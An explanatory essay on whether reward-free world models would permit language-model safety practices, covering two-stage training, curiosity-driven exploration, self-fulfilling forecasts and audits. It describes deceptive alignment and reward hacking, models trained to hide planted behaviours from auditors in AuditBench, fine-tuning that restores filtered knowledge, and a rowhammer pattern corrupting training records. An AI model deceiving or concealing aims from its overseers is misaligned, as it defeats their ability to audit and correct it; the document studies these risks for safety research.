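# Which language-model safety practices a goal-free world model would enable

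## Background: two-stage training in language models and world models in agents

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that predicts the agent's next observations from its past observations and, usually, its actions. Engineers build world models for robots, driving software and game-playing programs so that the system can compare the likely results of several actions before it takes one. A world model is goal-free, or reward-free, if its developers have trained it on prediction error alone and have not yet added anything that ranks outcomes as better or worse. Developers of large language models already work in a similar order, first training a network to predict text and then turning it into an assistant. Several safety practices depend on that order, and it is an open question whether they would also be available for an agent with a goal-free world model.

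### How a language model is made

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, a token being a word or a fragment of one. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific writing, and adjust its parameters $\theta$ so that it gives more probability to the tokens that in fact come next. For a single text of $T$ tokens, the loss that *ReMiT* (2026), a paper on language-model training, sets out comes to

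$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before position $t$. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the text is true, kind or useful.

Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer, more questions like those in an exam paper, or a hostile reply like those found on forums. All of these are plausible continuations, and the model has no settled character that would favour one of them.

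The later training that produces such a character is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the objective has the same form as the pretraining loss but counts only the tokens of the response, given the instruction. Developers may then train the model on pairs of better and worse answers and use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes it more likely to repeat those that scored well. For the largest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models, the attempts take place in a software sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scores the outcome. The preference pairs and the scores make the loss depend, for the first time, on a judgement about which outputs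 are better.

Post-training is the smaller stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give an unusually full timetable for a 32-billion-parameter model: about 47 days for pretraining and its associated phases, then about 9 days for post-training. They later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which adds about 4,700 chip-days, compared with roughly 40,700 for the main pretraining run. Much of this post-training went into mathematics, code and other skills, so the share that shaped the assistant's conduct was even smaller.

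The boundary between the stages has blurred, however. Many developers now insert midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and posttraining. Midtraining data often include code, mathematics and text already formatted as instructions and answers. Ettinger and colleagues include instruction data and written-out reasoning in this phase to prepare the model for posttraining. *K2-Horizon* introduces instruction-following examples earlier, among the roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens in its pretraining corpora. It adds records of agents performing tasks from the start of midtraining, in the chat format of the finished assistant. A base model made this way is still trained only on prediction error, but some of what it learns to predict is the behaviour of assistants pursuing tasks. A model can therefore acquire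 a purpose from its data as well as from its loss, and the same could happen to a world model.

### What the order of training makes possible

Developers can inspect the base model before training it into an assistant. They can test it for dangerous knowledge and examine its internal activations before any reward can shape its behavior to impress an examiner. They can also compare the network before and after each later step. Outsiders can do this too when developers publish the intermediate versions. The *K2-Horizon* release includes 380 of them.

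A base model is also useful as a simulator without further training. If a prompt begins like a negotiation transcript, the model will continue both sides without having to share either side's aims.

The remaining practice is to shape values late in training, with modest resources. One common explanation for why this works is that the base model can already produce the wanted behaviour, among many others. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that post-training mostly favours some pretrained patterns over others and seldom creates new ones. He adds that this might stop being true if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is scaled up enough.

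### The parts of a model-based agent

Suppose that a company builds a household robot with cameras, touch sensors and two arms. Its developers first train a world model on a large body of ordinary video and on the robot's own records, which pair the sensor readings with the motor commands that went out at the same moment. During this period the robot has no task of its own; human operators drive the arms, or the arms move at random. Only later do the developers give the robot something to want, such as a tidy kitchen. To act on that, it needs four parts:

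- **World model.** Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, describe an encoder that condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state $z_t$, and a predictor that gives probabilities for the next state and observation if the agent takes action $a_t$. Their definition also lets the model predict reward. A goal-free world model leaves that out.
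- **Reward.** This is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing at a given moment. A program may compute it (one point for each clean plate on the shelf), or a person may supply it.
- **Value function.** This is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. A loaded dishwasher earns nothing yet, but it deserves a high value because clean plates usually come of it.
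- **Planner.** This part proposes sequences of actions, runs each through the world model, and picks the one with the best score.

Some agents don't use a planner when they act. Instead, they follow a policy, a rule that maps states directly to actions, which they learned by practising on imagined experience inside the world model. The world model still influences what they do. Wang and colleagues note that such a policy can keep the biases of the imagined experience.

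### Two training signals, and how a plan gets its score

Different errors train the world model and the value function. In a simple form the two losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{world model:} \quad & \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_1 \\[4pt]
\text{value function:} \quad & \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(V(z_t) - G_t\bigr)^2
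\end{aligned}$$

The prediction loss is the one that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used for a robot arm. It measures the distance between the predicted representation of the next video frame, $\hat z_{t+1}$, and the representation of the frame that then arrived. The value loss follows the simplified account in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. Its target $G_t$ consists of the reward that came in over the next $n$ steps plus the agent's own estimate of what will follow:

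$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(z_{t+n}).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later reward count for less.

Reward appears in the value loss but not in the prediction loss. Developers can therefore finish training the world model before deciding what to reward, using recordings without scores. Training the value function first would be harder, because it takes the world model's internal states as input.

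When both parts exist, the planner can score a sequence of $H$ actions. It adds up the reward expected along the way and the value of the state in which the sequence ends:

$$S(a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{k-1}\,\hat r_{t+k} + \gamma^{H} V(\hat z_{t+H})\right].$$

The world model provides the states $\hat z$ and their probabilities, while the value function and a reward predictor turn those states into numbers.

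Suppose the household robot has to carry cups to the kitchen. It can carry them all in one trip, which takes one time step and ends with broken cups in 5 percent of the imagined runs, or make two safe trips, which take two steps. Let cups that arrive have value 10, broken cups value −20, and $\gamma$ be 0.9, with no reward on the way. The single trip scores 0.9 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20) = 7.65 and the two trips score 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the robot makes two trips. If the developers had set the value of broken cups at 0, the single trip would score 8.55 and the robot would choose it. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the robot's choice changes only because the value of broken cups does.

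### Where existing designs fit

Agents with all these parts differ in when reward enters their training. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari video games, is at one extreme. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained its model solely to predict rewards, values and the moves its search would choose. The model's internal state did not have to hold enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen. Such a model can hardly be trained before the reward is chosen, because the reward determines what information the model keeps.

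The Dreamer agents, which learn by practising in imagination, have instead moved towards separate training stages. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) learns to predict future sensory representations and rewards together. For Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a world model on video of people playing Minecraft. They then added outputs that predict actions and rewards for a given task, and finally improved the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined play. The world model learned mostly from watching video. With mouse and keyboard actions recorded for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it reached 85 percent of the fully labelled model's accuracy on one measure of image quality and 100 percent on another.

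Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, proposed in 2022, trains a model to predict learned representations rather than pixels, so that it can ignore unpredictable details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. V-JEPA 2 implements this idea and is the existing system most similar to the household robot. Assran and colleagues pretrained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze the video encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm controlled by people. They used no reward and no labels for the task or its success. After training, they specified each goal with a photograph of the desired scene. The planner sampled action sequences, scored each by the distance between its predicted end state and the photograph, refined the best ones, carried out the first action and planned again. In three reaching tasks, the arm got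 to within 4 centimetres of its target in laboratories absent from the training data. The system had no value function, and people had to supply intermediate photographs for it to pick up and place an object. A robot that looks after a kitchen for years would need far more built-in direction.

*Brain-like AGI* is Byrnes's term for a future artificial general intelligence that would learn as the human brain does within a lifetime. In *Foom & Doom 2* he places it in the broad category of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, where the actor selects what to do and the critic is the value function. He expects its safety profile to resemble MuZero's more than a language model's, although its world model would come from predicting sensory input. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he says its motives would come from a reward function that programmers write, and notes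 that MuZero would produce random outputs forever if its reward were fixed at zero. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning while it runs, so its world model would never be finished the way a base model is.

### The proposal

The proposal is to train the household robot's world model by prediction, then pause to apply the three language-model practices before attaching any goal.

1. **Audit it.** Developers would examine the world model for dangerous knowledge, for hidden aims that had crept in with the data, and for faulty concepts. A robot that cannot tell a sleeping person from a heap of blankets has a defect that no later choice of values will repair.
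2. **Simulate with it.** They would run the model forward under many courses of action, including some that no one would try in a real house, and study what it predicts for the robot and for the people nearby.
3. **Then give it values.** They would attach a reward, a value function and a planner, and define the wanted outcomes with concepts that the world model already contains, in the hope that this takes little further training.

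Each step seems plausible because of how language models work. Their predictions are text that people can read, and their pretraining, on Byrnes's account, turns the behaviour they observe directly into their own behaviour. The robot's world model, by contrast, predicts images, touch and joint positions, and predicting that a person will pick up a cup does not make the robot move its arms.

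## What it takes for a world model to be free of goals

Goals can heavily influence a world model even if it trains only on prediction error. Operators may have steered the household robot to complete a task while it recorded its data. People may act on the model's forecasts and so change the outcomes used to check them. Training might even produce a process inside the network that pursues its own goal.

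Freedom from goals therefore comes to four conditions. The training loss contains no reward. No goal guided the collection of the data. Training gives the model no incentive to change the world so that its predictions come true. And the trained network carries out no goal-directed computation. Four common ways of training a world model fare differently on them:

| Training set-up | No reward in the loss | No goal behind the data | No incentive to change the world | No goal-directed computation inside |
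|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive video | Met | Not met: people chose what to film | Met, because the recordings are fixed | Not guaranteed: the model must predict people who pursue goals |
| A robot's own logs | Met | Met only if the robot moved at random | Met for old logs; live use can bring feedback | Not guaranteed |
| Curiosity-driven explorer | Met for the world model, not for the exploring policy | Not met | Met for the world model, not for the exploring policy | Not guaranteed in the world model; the policy pursues a goal by design |
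| World model with a reward-prediction head | Not met | Depends on who or what collected the data | Met on fixed recordings | Not guaranteed: the model also learns what earns reward |

### Reward in the loss

Developers can check this condition by reading their own code. Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist World Model Pre-Training for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, took a standard recurrent world model and removed every term that depended on a task. What remained was

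$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p_\theta(o_t \mid z_t, h_t) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\theta(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\Vert\, p_\theta(z_t \mid h_t)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $o_t$ is the camera image, $h_t$ is the model's memory of earlier images and actions, and $z_t$ is its internal description of the present moment. The first term grows when the model reconstructs the image badly. The second term measures how much the model's description after seeing the image differs from the one it predicted beforehand, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term.

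One of the removed terms had trained the model to predict reward, and another had trained it to predict whether the episode would continue. In many simulated tasks an episode ends when the robot falls over, so learning to predict the ending also teaches the model something about what the task's designers wanted.

A reward-prediction head is a small output network that estimates reward from the world model's internal state. Adding one puts a term $-\ln p_\theta(r_t \mid z_t, h_t)$ into the loss. The model is still only predicting, because the term doesn't favor high rewards over low ones, and a model that correctly predicts a reward of zero isn't penalized. But the term harms the model's concepts, because training now pushes the internal state to keep whatever helps predict reward, leaving less room for everything else. If the reward counts plates on a shelf, the model may represent plates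 in fine detail and a nearby cat hardly at all. MuZero is the extreme case, since its model learns only what bears on reward, value and its own choice of moves. Developers can avoid the problem by attaching the head after pretraining and preventing its errors from altering the rest of the network.

Leaving reward out of pretraining need not make a world model much less competent. Zhao and colleagues trained one model of 280 million parameters for each of two benchmarks, using recordings from several kinds of simulated robot, and then fine-tuned them on 72 tasks. After 150,000 samples of new interaction, their agents scored about 35 percent higher than two widely used methods that start from scratch. The pretrained model was often not enough by itself, especially where rewards were hard to find, so the researchers also had to replay relevant old recordings and steer the robot back towards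 situations that the recordings covered. During fine-tuning, the world model kept learning with the same reward-free loss, but a task-driven policy now gathered the new data.

### Goals behind the data

A robot that moves its arms at random produces training data free of goals, but it will seldom open a drawer. Human operators open drawers on purpose, and their goals can make the model's predictions wrong. Suppose that the operators carry full cups slowly and empty cups fast, and that the camera cannot see into the cups. Most spills will then follow slow movements, so a model trained on these recordings will predict more spills after a slow command. A planner that relies on the model will move cups fast to avoid spills. The loss contained no reward, but the operators' efforts to avoid spills still led the model to treat slow movement as a cause of spills. A few hours of recordings in which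 the operators chose their speed by coin toss would correct much of this error.

The alternative is to let the robot gather its own data by curiosity. Sensorimotor AI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) contrasts extrinsic drives, as when a monkey presses a lever for juice, with intrinsic drives such as exploration and play, which are structured and adaptive without external reward. Engineers imitate intrinsic drives with an intrinsic reward, a number the agent computes from the state of its own learning. In *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), the predictive world model generates this reward, and a separate policy network learns to act on it.

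Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), is a clear example of how such a system works:

1. The agent trains a world model on everything it has recorded so far, with no task reward.
2. It also trains an ensemble, a group of small networks that start from different random weights. Each learns to predict an encoding of the next image from the current state and an action.
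3. For any imagined state and action, it computes how much the networks' predictions differ. This disagreement is the intrinsic reward.
4. It trains an exploration policy, inside the world model, to reach states where the disagreement will be high.
5. The policy acts in the real environment, the new recordings join the old ones, and the cycle starts again.

With $K$ networks, whose predictions are $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ and have the mean $\bar\mu$, the reward is essentially their variance:

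$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \mu_k(s_t, a_t) - \bar\mu(s_t, a_t)\rVert^2.$$

Four networks might predict that an unfamiliar kitchen drawer will open 0, 10, 20 and 30 centimetres when the robot pulls it, with a variance of about 167. After several pulls they predict 18, 20, 20 and 22, the variance falls below 3, and the policy explores elsewhere. Disagreement is a better guide here than prediction error. An agent rewarded for its errors could watch television static forever, since nobody can predict static. The ensemble's members would soon all predict the same average grey, so the reward for disagreement would vanish.

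Once developers have a task, they apply its reward function to the stored recordings and train a new policy in the same world model. This introduces the task reward late, as the household-robot proposal requires, but the agent was already pursuing a reward while it collected the data.

The same is true of theoretical work on reward-free exploration, where "reward-free" means only that nobody has yet chosen the final task. In the setting that Jin and colleagues defined in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent first explores an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Someone then supplies any number of reward functions, and for each one the agent must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best without exploring further. Jin and colleagues proved that a number of episodes proportional to $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by a power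 of $H$ and logarithmic factors, is enough. Their algorithm takes the states one by one, sets a temporary reward of 1 for arriving at that state and 0 for anything else, and learns to reach it by ordinary reinforcement learning. It then gathers data using a combination of the learned policies.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, by Rigter, Jiang and Posner, gives a good reason to let an explorer look for the model's weak points. It considers a world model that must serve many tasks in many environments. It shows that if the explorer seeks the largest model error in each environment, that error limits how far an ideal planner using the model can fall short on any task. The paper's algorithm therefore gathers more data from environments where the model is most uncertain. Reward functions were supplied only after this training, and the resulting policies were more robust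 across environments.

Developers can discard the explorer and keep the world model. Because the world model predicts what follows from the actions it is given, it need not contain the explorer's preferences, although those preferences determine which parts of the house it predicts well. But if the robot explores a real kitchen by curiosity, an agent with a goal will have acted there before the audit starts, which is awkward for the proposal. A toddler is one of the least predictable things in a house, so a policy rewarded for disagreement has an incentive to approach one. Developers who want the audit to come before any goal would have to use recorded video, human operators or random movement, or confine the explorer to a simulation.

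### Whether good prediction requires wanting something

Byrnes doubts that a world model can become very good without a goal to direct its learning. In a comment on *Research Agenda* (2025), a proposal for building a powerful world model with no agent attached, he gives the example of wrinkled shirts. A person who cared about them could learn far more about them than anyone has ever known, such as whether the patterns of the creases yield theorems or whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool wrinkles. There is endlessly more to learn, and possible inventions multiply even faster. He thinks only an agent that cares about something has a reason to study one of these things and ignore the rest.

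The argument applies to thinking as well as observing. Byrnes writes in *My AGI Threat Model* that an agent also needs an up-to-date value function to break a problem down. For example, the value function must assign value to the idea of inventing a better microscope before the agent has reason to work on the subproblems.

He supports this with an account of how the brain works. *Foom & Doom 2* locates the human reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where it marks pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his division of the brain into a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem, which begins much like an untrained neural network. If evolution supplies the steering subsystem and the learning subsystem is trained by experience, an infant has rewards from birth, before it has much of a world model. Human development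 would then have no stage like the pause in which developers hope to inspect a goal-free model.

But Byrnes also wrote in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021) that, as far as he could tell, the parts of the cortex that model sensory input train on prediction error alone, without reward. Reward affects them indirectly, by directing the eyes, the hands and the train of thought, and so determines what they have to predict. His objection therefore concerns the training data, not the reward-free loss.

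Models trained mostly on passive video, such as V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4, are the main evidence on the other side. Yann LeCun, in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, argues more generally that AI systems can learn how physical objects behave by watching video. The evidence supports this claim for reaching across a table, as V-JEPA 2's robot arm did. No reward directed the training, and the models became good enough to be useful.

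It is weaker evidence about science or invention, because the tasks were short and physical and people had already selected the data. Someone had pointed the camera at the part of the room where things were happening, and someone had thought the result worth uploading. *Research Agenda*, in replying to Byrnes, treats this kind of human selection as an advantage. Developers could assemble a dataset about the one phenomenon they want to understand, and a human operator could provide direction when the model's concepts have to be combined into something new. People would then supply the goals, which seems workable for a kitchen robot but would be slow for a system meant to make discoveries by itself for months.

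Some researchers would give up the two-stage order. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han and Pari (2025) distinguish today's useful language models from systems that reason robustly across domains, and they think general intelligence requires rewards during pretraining. If they are right, the most capable models would never pass through a goal-free stage. Forch, in an online debate with Byrnes, holds that an AI can't operate in the real world without first having a brain-like world model, unless its owners tolerate a great deal of damage. Both claims could be true if a modest world model comes first and a goal directs its later growth, but then an audit at the pause between the two stages would examine only the modest model.

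### Predictions that make themselves true

A forecaster can reduce its errors by learning about the world or by making the world match its forecasts. A household robot rewarded for accurate prediction might keep the curtains closed and visitors out. Byrnes's first safeguard against this is to train on guesses about things that have already happened, which he calls postdiction.

Most of what engineers call predictive training is postdictive in this sense. When a language model guesses a masked word, the word was probably on a web page years earlier, and the guess can't change it. Byrnes says the same of the brain. A person who opens a parcel expecting a book and finds a screwdriver is surprised only after light from the screwdriver has reached the eye. He contrasts this with a train passenger who expects at 8:00 to arrive early and gets in at 9:15. To learn from that as a prediction, the passenger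 would have to reconstruct what they knew and thought at 8:00 and correct that reasoning, which people rarely do. One reader objected that "postdiction" is the wrong word because each region of the brain predicts the activity of the region below it. Byrnes answered that what matters for safety is whether the target is already fixed when the guess forms. By that test, training on a robot's old logs is postdictive, however far ahead the model has to guess.

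Fixed targets are not enough to keep a world model free of goals if people act on its forecasts and the results enter later data. Byrnes's example is a learning system that follows share prices while people secretly watch its expectations. They buy when it expects a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it expects a fall, because they dislike betting against shares.

Suppose that prices would otherwise be equally likely to rise or fall, and that the buying after an "up" forecast raises the chance of a rise to 80 percent. Out of 100 "up" forecasts, 80 come true, compared with 50 out of 100 "down" forecasts. The system therefore makes 50 errors that train it to forecast "up" more often and only 20 that train it to forecast "down" more often.

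The drift also appears if the model outputs a probability $p$ of a rise and people buy whenever $p$ is above 0.5. If $p$ starts at 0.4, prices rise half the time, which is more often than forecast, so training raises $p$ towards 0.5. A small run of rises then pushes $p$ above 0.5, and people start buying. Prices now rise 80 percent of the time, so training raises $p$ to about 0.8. It tends to stay there because the forecasts now match how often prices rise. The average loss has fallen from 0.69 at even odds to 0.50 without the model learning anything about any company.

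No wish to manipulate the market is needed for this. Let $q(p)$ be the true chance of a rise, which depends on $p$ because people react to it, and suppose they buy more the surer the model is, so that $q$ changes smoothly. The slope of the expected loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p - q(p)}{p(1-p)} \;-\; q'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first part pulls the forecast towards the observed frequency. The second measures how much the model could lower its loss by moving the market. When $p$ is above one half and people act in line with the forecast, the second part favours a higher forecast, because that makes the predicted event more likely. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing how to adjust a network, treats each recorded outcome as a constant, so it omits the second part. Training by trial and error, which varies the forecast and keeps whatever lowers the loss, includes it.

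Byrnes recommends backpropagation over trial and error for a related reason. A network might by chance produce a pattern of memory accesses that flips bits elsewhere in the computer (an attack known as rowhammer) and corrupts the record of the network's errors. Trial and error would keep and refine that pattern. Backpropagation computes gradients only through the operations the programmers intended, so it has no systematic tendency to preserve the pattern.

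The share-price drift still occurs with backpropagation, because it comes entirely from the pull towards observed frequencies. Byrnes sees three ways to prevent it. People can leave the model alone until it has permanently stopped learning. They can read its forecasts but keep their reactions out of its future data. Or they can tell the model what they did, so that it learns that prices rise when people read its forecasts and buy.

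In an ordinary model-based agent, the world model receives the agent's own actions as input, so it can learn their effects. For example, a household robot's model that receives the motor commands can learn that people step aside when the robot drives towards them. Without the commands, it would learn that people step aside, but not that they do so because of the robot's driving. Safety equipment can bring this problem back. If engineers add an emergency brake that stops the robot whenever the model forecasts a collision, but leave the brake's action out of the model's inputs, the forecast collisions won't happen and the model will learn to stop forecasting them.

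The value function has no comparable protection. The agent acts on the value function's estimate of a state and only later corrects that estimate, based on the rewards that followed. Byrnes notes that this is genuine prediction, which could in principle give the value function an incentive to influence events.

### Aims inside the network

Even with a clean loss, fixed data and no feedback, training selects networks by their outputs, and many different internal computations give the same output. Byrnes proposed a criterion for which of these computations would be worrying. A processing step is "within-universe" if the algorithm performs it for reasons internal to the algorithm. It is "4th-wall-breaking" if its expected effects on the outside world make it more likely to occur. Every step has some outside effect, even if only a little heat from the chip, so a step counts as 4th-wall-breaking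 only if that effect helps explain why the step occurs.

A robot that repeats a movement because it brought reward breaks the fourth wall, but a simulated robot that learns in the same way does not, because all the consequences it learns from occur within the program. Self-knowledge alone does not break the fourth wall either. Byrnes imagines giving a model its own activations as something further to predict. The model might become quite good at forecasting them without ever choosing an activation to make the next forecast easier.

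Byrnes drew the line there because he expected predictors to contain mesa-optimisers, which are learned algorithms that search among options for the best one by some criterion. A world model might try several interpretations of a blurry image and keep the most promising one. Byrnes argued that a poor criterion would cause bad predictions until training corrected them, but would not hurt anyone. He thought the danger would come from computation aimed at the outside world, which a predictor has no incentive to develop. He used "incentive" to mean that each small step towards a behaviour improves the score, so training leads there gradually.

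Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had co-written an influential paper on mesa-optimisers, disagreed in the comments. He was worried about deceptive alignment, in which a network performs well during training so that it can later pursue an unrelated goal. That goal could be almost anything. The deception would work through the network's ordinary outputs, so the network would not need to tamper with the computer or use any other forbidden means.

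Byrnes had only a low-confidence hunch that ordinary training would produce a predictor whose every step is within-universe. He was much more confident that such a predictor, if it existed, would be harmless, because by definition none of its steps would occur for the sake of an outside effect. It would not steal computing power or resist being switched off, except by freak accident.

Hubinger replied that his main reason for expecting deception was that a deceptive network might be the simplest one that performs well, and training tends to find simple solutions, rather than that training rewards deception. Such a network would have its structure because that structure is simple to describe, regardless of its effects on the outside world, but it could still do great harm. Byrnes answered that simplicity and purpose can both explain the same structure. A particular weight could have its value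 because the best-scoring network has it, and also because that value forms part of a rowhammer attack. Hubinger accepted this but said it left a gap in Byrnes's argument, because simplicity could lead training to a network with outside aims even if the score gives no incentive for them.

Byrnes then questioned whether the deceptive network would be simpler. He argued that a robot trained by reinforcement learning to do a complicated job has to plan in the real world, since it would do terribly otherwise, and that the simplest network containing a planner might well attach it to some crude goal. A predictor could do just as well without any ability to plan real actions, and leaving that ability out should make it simpler. He also raised the likely objection that planning might not be a separate part of the network, and might come with the skills of modelling the world and searching among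 strategies, which good prediction requires. Hubinger confirmed that this objection was basically his view, and the exchange ended there.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a predictor needs extra complexity to plan in the real world. Neither of them produced a trained network that would settle it. Later criticism has weakened some of the general case for deception. The counting argument infers that scheming is likely from the large number of possible schemers. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope against this argument and judges that it provides practically no evidence. This gives less reason to assume from the start that a trained network hides an aim, but it does not answer Hubinger's specific point about skills that a network already gains by learning to predict.

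To forecast what a person in the kitchen will do next, a household robot's world model has to represent that the person is looking for the salt and will try the cupboard after the drawer. It must therefore be able to model a plan, at least someone else's, and a simulated planner may carry risks of its own. But the model doesn't need to choose the robot's actions. In Zhao and colleagues' design, as in V-JEPA 2, those actions are inputs, and the loss measures only errors in the predicted observations. If developers also trained the model to predict logged motor commands that a planner had produced, the most accurate model would have to reproduce much of the planner, including its goals. Using motor commands only as inputs removes one direct reason for a planner to form inside the model.

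Byrnes was more optimistic about a world model built as an explicit network of probabilistic relations, whose nodes other parts of the agent constantly inspect, than about a deep neural network, where nobody knows what a middle layer is computing. Almost all current world models are deep neural networks. He also thought that proving the predictive part safe would be "an infinitesimal step" towards a safe agent, because he expected the greater danger to come from the value function.

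## What an audit can establish before an agent has goals

An audit during the pause between the two stages can examine the household robot's knowledge but not its goals, because it doesn't have any yet. In language models, researchers have mostly looked for dangerous knowledge in base models and for hidden aims in finished assistants.

### Dangerous knowledge in a base model

An auditor can test a model's knowledge with an exam. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove biology that might help someone build a weapon. They tested every model's knowledge of that biology indirectly, using harmless proxy questions. They left out formal instruction tuning, so the models were close to base models.

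Their filter first searched each document for words on a blocklist. The stronger version dropped every document with at least two blocklisted words, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The weaker version also passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance.

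Anyone who always picked the longest answer would have scored 46 percent on the original four-option test. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, because an auditor would otherwise have mistaken skill at guessing for knowledge.

A model can also fail an exam on knowledge it contains, so the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains an existing model to scramble its processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contain little about bioweapons, so the knowledge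 must have already been there. The speed of relearning therefore helps an auditor distinguish missing from suppressed knowledge.

A model's lack of knowledge still gives only limited assurance, because the model may be able to act on a fact it never learned once someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well.

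Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead of whole documents from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. A model trained on unfiltered text could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, at predicting medical writing with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both kinds of filtering worked better as models grew. Single tokens matter because models learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through them. Anyone filtering video for the household robot would face the same difficulty, since a film about baking may show somebody forcing a lock in the background.

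Filtering training data seems to work less well on tendencies than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without precise knowledge. This guess fits the results so far. If it is right, developers can remove a fact by removing its sources, but can't remove a tendency this way.

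### Hidden aims in a trained assistant

Auditors looking for hidden aims have worked mainly on assistants. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 test models from one finished assistant, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour was slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

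The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents in which evaluators described a fictional model that behaved that way. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked. To make the test realistic, the researchers had to train them again to stop confessing, either by showing them better replies or by also penalising the confessions.

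The auditor was an AI agent that questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58 percent. In that tool, a helper model wrote many different openings of plain text, and the target continued them without any chat format, much as a base model would. A related tool made the target write the user's next message. With this tool, the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how it had been planted. Ordinary conversation had rarely exposed the behaviour, because the assistant had learned to hide it in its own replies, but it still showed in the model's predictions of what other people would write.

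Tools that read the model's internal activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with the harsher concealment training. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and then gone through the harsher training. On these, the success rate averaged 22.2 percent across all tools, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that real hidden aims might be even harder to find, because the narrow fine-tuning used on these models changes only a small and fairly readable part of a network.

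In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, which Sheshadri and colleagues mention, three of four teams of human auditors also found a model's planted objective, although the researchers had trained the model to conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, or scoring well in ways the designers did not intend.

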